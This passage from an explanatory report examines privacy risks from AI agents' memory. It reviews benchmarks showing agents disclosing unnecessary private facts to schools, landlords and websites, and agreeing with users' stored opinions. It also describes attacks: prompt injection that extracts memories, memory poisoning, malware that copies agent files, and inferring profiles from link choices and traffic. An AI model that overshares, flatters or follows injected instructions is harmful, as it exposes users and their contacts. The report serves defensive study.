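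Studies of social networks have shown that a provider could combine its users' data to learn about people who never joined. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) describes "full shadow profiles", in which a network uses the contact lists its members upload to infer the age, gender or home location of people without accounts. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, found that members' email contacts were enough to deduce many of the relationships between non-members. Neither study is evidence that the providers of today's agents combine different users' files on the same contact. The sharing that TIME found in Muse's instructions concerned general lessons with names removed, not pages about contacts.

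Agents that exchange messages can also join the parts. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark for networks of different users' agents, includes a privacy instruction to consider whether a detail could reveal something private when combined with other known facts. The instruction is sensible, but Teresa's agent can't follow it reliably because it doesn't have access to what the friend's agent has read about the flat.

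How many people a provider could reach depends on how many contacts its users have. Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023), in *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, modelled the Cambridge Analytica case, in which a Facebook app collected data about the friends of everyone who installed it. From 270,000 installations, the model predicted that the app would reach 68 million profiles, close to the 70.6 million American accounts that Facebook later reported. If a share $p$ of people install an app at random, the chance that it reaches a non-user with $d$ friends is approximately

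$$1-(1-p)^d.$$

If 1% of people used the same screen-reading agent, someone with 100 contacts would have a 63% chance of appearing in at least one user's data. At 5%, the chance would be over 99%, and an average of five users' agents would hold data about that person. But friends tend to adopt products together, so some people would appear in many users' data and others in none. The Facebook app also collected friends' profiles, whereas an agent collects only what a contact happened to send or share.

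### The comparison with an address book

On one view, an agent's notes on contacts are a more convenient form of something people have long done. Address books contain birthdays and children's names, diaries describe quarrels, and people don't usually ask a sister's permission before writing down that she can't eat shellfish. Karin benefits when Teresa remembers such things, and requiring Karin's consent for every note would intrude on Teresa's life as well. Email companies have also spent decades storing messages from people who aren't their customers.

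The comparison is fair for a note that Teresa asks the agent to keep, but weaker for notes that it makes on its own. Her address book contains what she chose to write, and a reader can learn little else from it. An agent can infer a pregnancy from a calendar entry and record it before the family knows. The people around Karin may also reveal a good deal about her, even if the agent has nothing from Karin herself. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) found that social ties alone could provide 95% of the accuracy achievable in predicting a person's activity on a social platform. That figure is a theoretical limit for predicting online behaviour and doesn't measure how much of Karin's private information her friends reveal.

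A paper diary can outlast any agent, but somebody has to open it and remember what to look for. Teresa may have forgotten Wednesday's conversation by the time Karin finds a new job. Three years later, an agent could still retrieve the conversation while helping to write a speech for Karin's wedding anniversary.

Scale matters mainly because of the provider's access. A company with a million users' files on its servers could search them all for information about Karin, unless it has made that technically impossible, whereas nobody can search a million address books kept in separate homes. Email providers already hold much of the same raw material, but an agent adds a summary of each person that is much easier to search and combine than years of messages. If Teresa's agent kept its notes only on her own computer, and saved only what she asked it to remember about Karin, it would be close to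 an address book. Muse's pages on contacts, which are stored in Meta's cloud, are very different from an address book.

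## How agents disclose what they remember during ordinary tasks

A file about Karin does her limited harm while it stays in an agent's storage, but agents also write messages and fill in forms, and facts from memory can end up in them. Suppose Teresa asks her agent to tell the school that Karin will collect the children on Thursday. The school needs only Karin's name and the day. But the agent's input also contains the entry it saved on Saturday, so the agent writes that Teresa has chemotherapy on Thursday and that her sister, who is out of work, is free to come. The message tells the school who is coming, but it also gives the school a written record of something Karin said in confidence and of a diagnosis the agent had only guessed.

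An agent can disclose personal facts during an ordinary task without any attacker. When it writes to a school, for example, the model draws on everything in its input, and unless a developer adds labels, nothing there marks which facts the school may have. Extra detail often makes a request sound more reasonable. Training may also encourage the model to include it, since *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness can make models share more from memory than they should. Facts can also reach a website through a form, a search box or a click.

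### Messages written from a full memory

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured this with ten invented people. The model's memory held about 147 facts about each person, covering areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each person also had about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms in an emergency room. In an average task, the message needed about 7 of the facts and should have left out about 84. It was unclear whether the message should include the remaining 56 or so, and the researchers did not score them.

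One of the invented people is a nurse whose licence was suspended from September 15, 2024, and one of the tasks is to negotiate a lease with a landlord. To label whether the date should be shared in this task, the researchers had GPT-5 answer ten times in each of three roles: a person who distrusts organisations that ask for data, a person who weighs the risks and benefits, and a person who is generally trusting. A label counted only if all the answers agreed, and here they agreed that the date should be withheld. The model under test then received everything stored in memory about the nurse and an instruction to write the message. Its message to the landlord included the fact that the South Carolina Board of Nursing had suspended the licence on that date.

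Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the message against the list of facts and recorded a violation. It counted a fact only when the message stated its entire value, so it would have recorded nothing for "I can't work as a nurse at the moment". The suspended licence is somewhat relevant because it explains a lower income, which matters to a landlord, but the negotiation requires disclosing at most the income. The same date would probably belong in a letter to the nurse's lawyer.

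The table covers models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model disclosed at least once when it should have withheld them, across all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
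| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These figures are easy to misread. GPT-5 did not disclose a quarter of the forbidden facts in each message. An average fact should stay out of about 26 of the 46 tasks, which at five attempts each gives a model some 130 chances to disclose it. If each message has a probability $p$ of containing the fact, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure is

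$$1-(1-p)^{130}.$$

This reaches 25% when $p$ is only about 0.2%. With 84 forbidden facts per task, even that rate would put one of them into roughly every fifth or sixth message. The true average of $p$ is probably higher, because agents are more likely to mention some facts than others and a fact disclosed ten times counts only once.

The number of disclosed facts grows with use. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after a single task to 9.6% after 40, or about 14 of a person's facts. With five attempts at each task, the rate reached 25.1%, or about 37 facts, because the model disclosed different facts when it received the same prompt again. One careful draft therefore doesn't guarantee that the next will be as careful. In a separate test with five people, the researchers kept the necessary facts constant and gradually added unnecessary ones to memory. Violations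 rose steadily, while the completeness of the messages stayed level.

GPT-5 was fairly good at choosing the right area of life but worse at choosing facts within it. When it wrote to a university's financial aid office, it disclosed 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't. Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, but the improvement levelled off. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with little loss of completeness.

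Privacy instructions were less successful. The strictest of three prompts told GPT-5 to include the minimum and to put privacy above everything else. GPT-5 then disclosed less, but it also left out more of what the recipient needed. A prompt that stressed finishing the task had the opposite effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that cautious wording mostly makes the model say less overall. But some models are better at choosing what to disclose. In their comparison, GPT-5 had a higher completeness score than Llama 3.3 and a much lower violation rate.

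GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also produced the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), a study of whether reorganizing memory reduces unwanted use of it, raises two more problems with the data. Many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and much of the released dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels may be deliberate, since the researchers left a pair unlabelled when the three roles disagreed.

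### Leakage between areas of life

An agent can also misuse memory when it answers its own user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, on 500 cases. Each case paired a question with between 4 and 16 remembered facts. In 200 cases, some of the facts concerned a different area of life from the question. If Teresa asked for a cake recipe for the school fair, an answer that brought up her falling salary would fail. Another 200 cases tested for what the researchers call memory-induced sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stored belief when the question calls for an objective answer. If the agent had stored Teresa's opinion that ginger works better than any tablet, and she asked which remedies for nausea have the best evidence, a sycophantic model would put ginger first. In the last 100 cases, a good answer had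 to draw on the memory.

The table shows eight of the models. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Leakage between areas | Flattery | Failure to use helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
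| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 98% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show little leakage in the first column, but the last column suggests that they made little use of memory of any kind. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used helpful memories and still leaked in fewer than a fifth of cases, so a model can evidently be good at both using memories and withholding them. Across all 18 models, the highest leakage rate was 61%, for memories of educational and formative experiences leaking into answers to questions about health.

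The researchers made the cases hard by using a search procedure that generated variations and kept those that made several models fail. People then checked that the results were realistic. A model failed a case if any of three answers was bad. Pulipaka and colleagues regard the flattery cases as close to everyday use, but the same kind of search produced both sets, so a median of 98% probably overstates what users would see. The memories themselves caused much of the problem. When the researchers replaced them with random memories from other cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original rate.

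They also tried several remedies. Prompting five of the models to ignore memories by default reduced both kinds of failure but suppressed useful personalisation. A longer prompt, which an automatic optimiser had refined on examples of failures, struck a better balance between reducing failures and preserving useful personalisation. It included instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as fact.

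Another remedy was to give the models only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, leakage dropped from 50% to 0% and flattery from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the cases that needed memory, up from 20%. When a second model chose the memories, leakage fell only to 31%, but failures to use helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%. Flattery hardly changed.

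In all these cases, only the user reads the answer, and the user already knows the facts. An outsider learns them only if the user forwards the answer or pastes it into a document. The results therefore show how poorly models keep areas of the user's life separate, which is part of the problem with the message to the school, but they do not measure disclosure to anyone else.

### What agents tell websites

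*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents acting on web pages followed data minimization, the principle that an organisation or system should collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The agents attempted 246 tasks on private copies of a Reddit-like forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with a chat, email or note that mixed useful information with sensitive facts the task did not require. In one case, an agent had to comment on a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned the upcoming absence of someone named Rachel. The agent approved the code and mentioned the absence in its comment.

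The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each action contained such a fact. They then added a prompt with an explanation of what counts as sensitive and worked examples. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy prompt | Tasks completed | With privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
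| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

No agent completed half of the tasks. An agent can't leak anything in a comment box it never reaches, so more capable agents with the same disposition might have leaked more. Writing long texts carried the most risk. At least one model leaked information in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The privacy prompt cut the forum figure to 18, but in the other 150 tasks it only reduced the number with leaks from 73 to 55.

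Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether sharing a given fact would be acceptable, and they conclude that this kind of test overstates how well models protect private facts. However, their comparison table lists task-completion scores where the agents' privacy scores should be. With the correct scores, the conclusion holds for only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o protected the facts in 91.5% of cases when asked about sharing them, but in 63.8% when carrying out tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both, and the two Llama models did better when carrying out tasks.

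An agent can reveal facts about its user to a website through clicks and browsing as well as typed text. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Brave, the browser company that employs some of the researchers, summarizes the work in *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, using the example of a divorced woman who needs glucose tests. Her agent could type that she is divorced into the search box, or type "single mom", which implies it. It could also click on a product for divorce parties, or browse products for single mothers until the pattern reveals that she is divorced. A filter that checks only typed text would miss the clicks and browsing.

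The study used 180 shopping tasks, each with an invented shopper's background in the prompt. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, on two agent frameworks, Browser Use and AutoGen, for a total of 1,080 runs. On Amazon, GPT-4o with Browser Use explicitly disclosed an irrelevant fact 905 times through clicks and similar actions (about ten per task) and 182 times through typing (about two per task). The researchers present this fivefold difference as a main finding, but on eBay the same model and framework disclosed more through typing (58 times) than through clicks (28 times).

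Many of these disclosures were also mild. In the published sample queries, all three models left out irrelevant health details but added lifestyle preferences, such as a massage function for an office chair. One invented shopper says she wants test strips that connect to her phone by Bluetooth. The researchers label that wish irrelevant, so an agent that clicks on a Bluetooth product is counted as committing a violation even though she asked for that feature. The model that judged each step could also read the agent's notes and next goal, which Amazon cannot see. The totals are therefore better evidence that clicks reveal information than of how much harm the clicks do.

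In a small test with 13 shoppers, a short warning not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosures from 58.9% to 86.0%. Roh and colleagues suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the facts it was meant to ignore. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better. It also raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points, although success fell slightly in one of the eBay settings. However, this approach requires someone to work out beforehand which facts are relevant.

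The team also gave ten prompts to each of three commercial products. Perplexity's Comet pasted an entire forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into the search field of a directory of therapists. ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's own browser disclosed no irrelevant information. Ten prompts is a small sample, and Brave had an interest in the result.

In autumn 2025, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues tested what personal details eight agents would give an unfamiliar shop (*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, 2025). They invented a user called Sarah and gave each agent her email address, ZIP code, username and password through an earlier chat, a personalisation setting, a connected Gmail account or the browser's saved data, depending on which the agent supported. They then asked each agent to find the cheapest pair of shoes. One of the pages it reached offered a discount in return for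 a personal detail, or hid the price until the visitor supplied one.

Browserbase's Director gave the shop Sarah's email address, ZIP code and login in every test where they had appeared earlier in the chat. In further tests, it also disclosed her age, gender, race, sexual orientation and credit card number. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, running Claude Sonnet 4, disclosed the same kinds of information except the card number. It said it would enter the number, but a safety alert stopped it. In two of its six basic tests with the earlier chat, it asked the user what to do. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her ZIP code and age, and only when the page withheld the price. ChatGPT agent once worked out a ZIP code from its internet address and submitted it. Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Google's Project Mariner and Browser Use did not disclose Sarah's details. They usually entered made-up values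 or reported that they could not see the price.

Sarah had told the agents that she used the same username and password on most sites. An agent might take that as permission to log in, but it doesn't explain why a shoe shop would be sent her sexual orientation. For products without saved memory, the earlier chat was the start of the same conversation, so those results are more about how agents use their current input than about long-term memory. Browserbase dismissed the report, and Anthropic asked for more information.

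### Newer agents

Most of the models in these studies now have successors, and ChatGPT agent and Atlas no longer exist. Two 2026 studies of more recent agents still find frequent leaks.

In June, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents for *Capable but Careless* on 117 scenarios with a messenger, calendar, to-do list and three other apps. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. Some scenarios placed the forbidden item next to the one the agent needed, some used a vague request, and others involved a recipient who shouldn't see the information. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%; the average was 67.9%. Both models usually completed the task.

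Agents leaked information both when they read the apps' contents as text, as in the main test, and when they worked through the rendered apps, so replacing screenshots with text does not solve the problem. Three simple interventions reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the runs in which the agent attempted the task, and the agents also completed more of their work. These results and those of the detailed prompt in AgentDAM suggest that instructions can work better than the failed one-line warning on Amazon did.

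*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent measurement, tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across 11 applications. In one example, a recruiter asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive record from the background check. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points.

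How often the agents leaked information depended heavily on its type. On average, they leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and social security numbers 29.4%, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. Agents seem to recognise a card number as private wherever it appears, but whether a booking or preference is private depends on who reads it. The agents leaked information from calendars most often, so Teresa's hospital dates are more exposed than her bank card.

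*FORGETMENOT* audited commercial memory and found, in one experiment with outgoing email, that Google's Gemini passed stored facts to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The outside content in that experiment may have been written to provoke a disclosure, so the rate may reflect attacks more than accidental disclosure during ordinary tasks.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of cases in June, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 32.5% in October. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, so these rates do not show that the newer model is worse.

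| Study | Who receives the information | What counts as a leak | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | The recipient of a message | The full value of a forbidden fact | Share of facts leaked at least once in all tasks and attempts |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The user | An irrelevant memory that affects the answer | Share of cases with at least one bad answer in three |
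| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | A website | A sensitive, unnecessary fact in an action | Share of tasks |
| Roh and colleagues | A website | An unnecessary fact typed, clicked or implied | Number of disclosures, and disclosures per action |
| Ukani and colleagues | An unfamiliar shop | A real personal detail in a form | Which agents disclosed which details |
| Goel and Gurevych | The recipient of a message or post | Any forbidden item, including a paraphrase | Share of scenarios |
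| Guo and colleagues | A person outside the permitted group | A protected fact that reaches that person | Share of tasks |

How a study counts disclosures can change its result more than the agent's behaviour does. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of disclosing a certain fact in any one message, a test of a single message would report 0.2%. A test that fails the agent if any of three answers discloses the fact would report 0.6%, and one that counts any disclosure across the 130 messages in CIMemories would report about 23%. None of these tests would count a secret that the agent had to piece together from several sessions, which is the risk Yang and colleagues measured with MemJoin.

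The choice of test cases also affects the measured leak rates. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, and they advise using their rates to compare agents, not to estimate leaks in real use. Guo and colleagues rewrote their tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for an update that a reader could understand without any other document. Real requests are sometimes like that, but nobody has measured how often.

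GPT-4o's ranking varied widely between tests. It had the lowest violation rate of eight models in CIMemories and the second-lowest leakage of 18 in PersistBench. But in AgentDAM it had the second-highest rate of six, and on Amazon with Browser Use it made more explicit disclosures through clicks than either of the other two models. This is possibly because GPT-4o often left stored memories unused, so it disclosed less in its messages, while in the web tests the private facts came with the task and were hard to overlook.

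## How outsiders obtain or reconstruct the profile

Even if an agent never mentions Teresa's treatment to the school, outsiders can learn about it by copying the agent's files, watching its traffic or studying what it writes. Some of them need the stored profile, but encrypting the agent's memory would not stop those who build their own profile from its behaviour.

| Who is looking | What they can see | Source of their profile |
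|---|---|---|
| Other software on the device | Memory files and snapshots | The stored profile |
| Someone who plants instructions in a page or message | Whatever the agent sends them | The stored profile |
| The operator of a website | Which links the agent follows | Rebuilt from its choices |
| The operator of a network | Site names, and the size and timing of encrypted traffic | Rebuilt from its traffic |
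| A reader of the agent's messages | The finished text | Rebuilt from traces that memory leaves in the text |
| The provider, and courts or police through it | Stored chats, screenshots and memories | The stored profile |

### Other software on the device

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps its memory in ordinary text files. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported that malware had copied OpenClaw files from a user's computer. The files included an email address, a private cryptographic key, the agent's operating principles and its memory. The malware searched the disk for promising file types and folder names and had no function specific to agents. Hudson Rock says the memory files "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events, but it inferred this from the agent's instructions and did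 not publish the contents. The thief also got an access token. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an attacker could use the token to connect to the victim's agent remotely if the computer accepted outside connections.

OpenAI's Computer History also stores its summaries on a Mac as unencrypted text, so similar malware could copy them. Microsoft's Recall encrypts its snapshots, and Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that only operations inside a protected area of the computer can use the keys.

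In 2026, security researcher Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that obtains Recall's contents without breaking the encryption. Windows has to decrypt the snapshots to display them, and it passes them to a program outside the protected area. Once the user has signed in to Recall, other software running under the same account can take the decrypted screenshots, their text and related data from that program. It doesn't need administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Hagenah also found that he could extract screenshots and read some of their metadata without any sign-in.

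Hagenah reported his findings to Microsoft on March 6. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". One reasonable argument for this position is that malware running under Teresa's account can already read many of her files. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* also notes that the tool doesn't force Windows to do anything new and that a full fix might require rebuilding the system's foundations. But Microsoft promises in its description of Recall to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is close to what Hagenah demonstrated. Recall also lets such malware take more, since the malware could collect months of past screens at once.

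Encryption protects Teresa well if somebody steals her laptop while it is switched off, but much less if malware runs while she is using it. Keeping fewer snapshots and deleting them sooner would help more against malware.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection means placing text in content an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to Teresa's computer. A comment under a blog post may be enough if her agent reads it, has her memories in its input and can send information out, for example by opening a web address that contains the information.

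In November 2025, the security company Tenable reported in *HackedGPT* that it had found seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which exposed users' memories and chat history. As a precaution, OpenAI had assigned browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which could not access the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how its researchers obtained the memories anyway. They could do this because the main model still had to read SearchGPT's output. SecurityWeek adds that the researchers could also plant memories.

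In January 2026, the security company Varonis published *Reprompt*, an attack on the personal version of Microsoft's Copilot that began when the user clicked a genuine Microsoft link. The researchers extracted the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and the attack continued after the user closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

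These demonstrations show that such thefts are possible but not how often they would succeed. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) compared two ways of disguising an instruction. One worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%) and the other in 121 of 168 (72%). In the same study, ChatGPT also sent out invented personal data in a web address, though only as a proof of concept. Because success rates depend so much on wording, a product that resists one set of attacks may still fail against another.

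Malicious text that an agent saves to memory can remain there after the page it came from is gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that agents retrieve long-term memories without checking where they originated, so a stranger's sentence can resurface weeks later as if the agent had written it. The study found that attacks succeeded more often the more aggressively an agent read and wrote memory, and that existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in the memory file, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Some agents cleaned up their files after an attack, while others moved the risky instruction to a place they trusted more.

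An agent that recorded the source of every memory could later treat text from strangers with suspicion. It would be more reliable to keep Teresa's health notes out of the agent's input whenever it reads pages that strangers can edit, because an injected instruction can't extract notes that aren't in the input.

### What a website operator learns from an agent's choices

A website's operator can also learn about Teresa without giving her agent any improper instruction. Suppose she asks what helps against nausea, and the agent opens a page with four links, on pregnancy, migraine, travel sickness and chemotherapy. If the agent's memory contains the chemotherapy entry, it will probably follow the fourth link, and the operator will see that request. A choice among $k$ links reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so four links reveal up to two bits. The next page can link to narrower topics within chemotherapy.

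*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SNOOP, a system that automates this process. The attacker must be able to add a reference link to a page the agent visits and must run the site behind that link. The attacker doesn't know the user's question and can't see the agent's visits to other sites. SNOOP records each choice the agent makes and prepares narrower options for the next one. It saves its progress so it can resume when the agent returns.

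The researchers tested four agents, each with three models released in 2026, on 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of conversation involving 26 user personas. SNOOP needed about six choices per question. On the forum questions, it recovered 92% of the main concepts, and 87% of the concepts it named were right. These figures leave out the 6% of attempts that produced no usable series of choices. From the conversations, it rebuilt profiles containing 87% of the recorded facts about the users, and about 75% of the facts in a typical profile were right.

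A control test confirmed that the information came from the agents' choices. When the researchers replaced those choices with random ones, the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, dropped from about 0.8 to 0.1.

Spreading the questions over several steps succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 14% for trying to obtain the same detail in one step. In a smaller test, SNOOP's basic method identified the right option among four 93.8% of the time. If four successive choices were equally reliable and independent, the whole sequence would be right $0.938^4$, or 77%, of the time. The measured 49% is lower, probably because finer distinctions are harder.

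The test conditions favoured the attacker. Liang and colleagues found which pages the agents tended to open early in their tasks, then added the link to 2,600 of them in a stored copy of the web. A real attacker would need to control or alter a page that Teresa's agent visits. The agents were also answering research questions, not working inside personal accounts.

Four existing defences lowered the F1 scores by at most 0.03. They check for planted instructions, actions unrelated to the task or private data in outgoing messages, and following a relevant link involves none of these. The researchers therefore built a defence that downloads every link on a page and lets the agent choose among the local copies, so the operator sees requests for every link. The rebuilt profiles contained even more of the true facts (99%), but their precision fell to 27%, so the attacker could no longer tell which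 facts were true. The agents downloaded more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long. This defence suits reading better than shopping, because opening every link in a pharmacy account might cancel an order.

### What a network operator learns from traffic

An internet provider or an employer's network department can't read encrypted pages, but it can usually see the names of the sites a computer contacts and the size and timing of the data. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what this information reveals about people who run research agents on their own computers. These agents visit 70 to 140 sites per question, in a quick burst that is easy to distinguish from a person's browsing.

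The researchers ran agents on known questions and recorded the sites the agents visited. They gave a language model five of these site lists, each paired with its question, and asked it to guess the question behind a new list. GPT-4 rated how similar each guess was to the original question on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main test of 20 questions, the guesses averaged 0.77 for purpose and 0.74 for the kind of source needed, but only 0.52 for subject. These scores measure average similarity, not the share of questions an observer could reconstruct, although the paper's summary describes the first two as recovering over 73% of the prompts' functional and domain knowledge.

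The test of personal traits used invented people, each with 32 traits such as age and political views. An agent worked through three to five questions for each person in each of seven sessions. The table compares what the observer could infer after three sessions with what it could infer after all seven. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

| | Three sessions | Seven sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Traits scoring above 0.7, for most people | 6–10 | 12–14 |
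| Average score, demographic traits | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average score, occupational traits | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Average score, values and personality | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Average score, behaviour | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The number of well-inferred traits rose considerably, to 19 for some people, while the average scores rose only modestly. Guessing the most common answer every time would also do well on some of the highest-scoring traits, such as health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), because most American adults are insured and few are veterans. The researchers had written five of each person's traits into the questions, either openly or as hints, and those traits were generally easier to infer.

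*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that run in the cloud, where an observer sees only encrypted traffic between the user and the agent. An agent that generates an image produces a pause followed by a large burst of data, while a text conversation produces a steadier flow. A classifier used such patterns to identify which of 50 specialised agents somebody was using, with 86.7% accuracy. The researchers then inferred the person's occupation from the mix of agents, since a programmer and a doctor would use different ones.

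The researchers sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted an answer as correct if the right group was among the top three guesses. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The method's accuracy was 73.9% for 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and 58.9% for simulated users across all 923 occupations. For 49 real participants, it was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred to use. Accuracy rose with the number of different agents in a person's history. Teresa, who uses one general agent for everything, would probably reveal less about her occupation than somebody with ten specialised ones.

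Both methods did much worse on conversations when Liang and colleagues retested them. The F1 score of Jeong and colleagues' method fell from 0.73 on separate forum questions to 0.08 on conversations, and the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' first guess fell from 43% to 16%. Liang and colleagues had to change both methods for the new tests, which may have weakened them, but the results suggest that neither would work equally well on every kind of task.

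Neither attack needs the agent's memory, so deleting or encrypting it would make no difference. Jeong and colleagues found that sending one decoy question alongside each real one lowered the observer's score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61. The score also fell to 0.61 when the agents visited only a tenth of the usual sites, and their reports received almost the same quality score as before. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the sites from Teresa's internet provider, but the VPN company can then see them. Running the agent in the cloud also hides the sites from her internet provider, but the agent's provider can then see all her browsing.

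### What a reader learns from the agent's text

Most tests for privacy leaks by agents check whether a message states or clearly implies a private fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking text can pass such a check and still reveal what was in the model's input.

The researchers first gave eight models a random number to keep secret and asked them for unrelated things, such as a list of numbers. The models tended to avoid the secret number, which revealed it. If a model chose evenly among the numbers from 00 to 99 except 47, a list of about 450 numbers would on average omit only one other number. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, so the researchers trained small decoding models on each target model's output patterns.

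With the most revealing prompts, the decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude and 44% from Gemini. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, revealed nothing about secrets of four digits or more. Open-ended prompts revealed almost nothing about any secret.

Stronger privacy instructions sometimes made the problem worse. With a short instruction, the decoder did no better than chance on Claude Opus 4.6, but with a long, emphatic one it identified 64% of the digits. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the emphasis makes the model avoid the secret more thoroughly, which leaves a clearer gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed its secret under every wording.

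The experiment closest to Teresa's situation used one of the invented people from CIMemories. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages with 15 randomly selected memories in its input, and a classifier predicted whether a particular memory had been included. It detected 64% of the memories that were in the input but also wrongly flagged 32% of those that were not. If only one in ten of the facts a reader suspected were really in memory, about 18% of the classifier's detections would be correct. At a much stricter setting, the classifier detected 14% of the memories, compared with 8% for a model that looked only for explicit statements.

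The effect on personal memories is real but weak. The test covered only one invented person and one model. Someone reading the text must also know which model wrote it and be able to train on that model's output. A school secretary wouldn't do this, but a company that receives thousands of messages from agents might.

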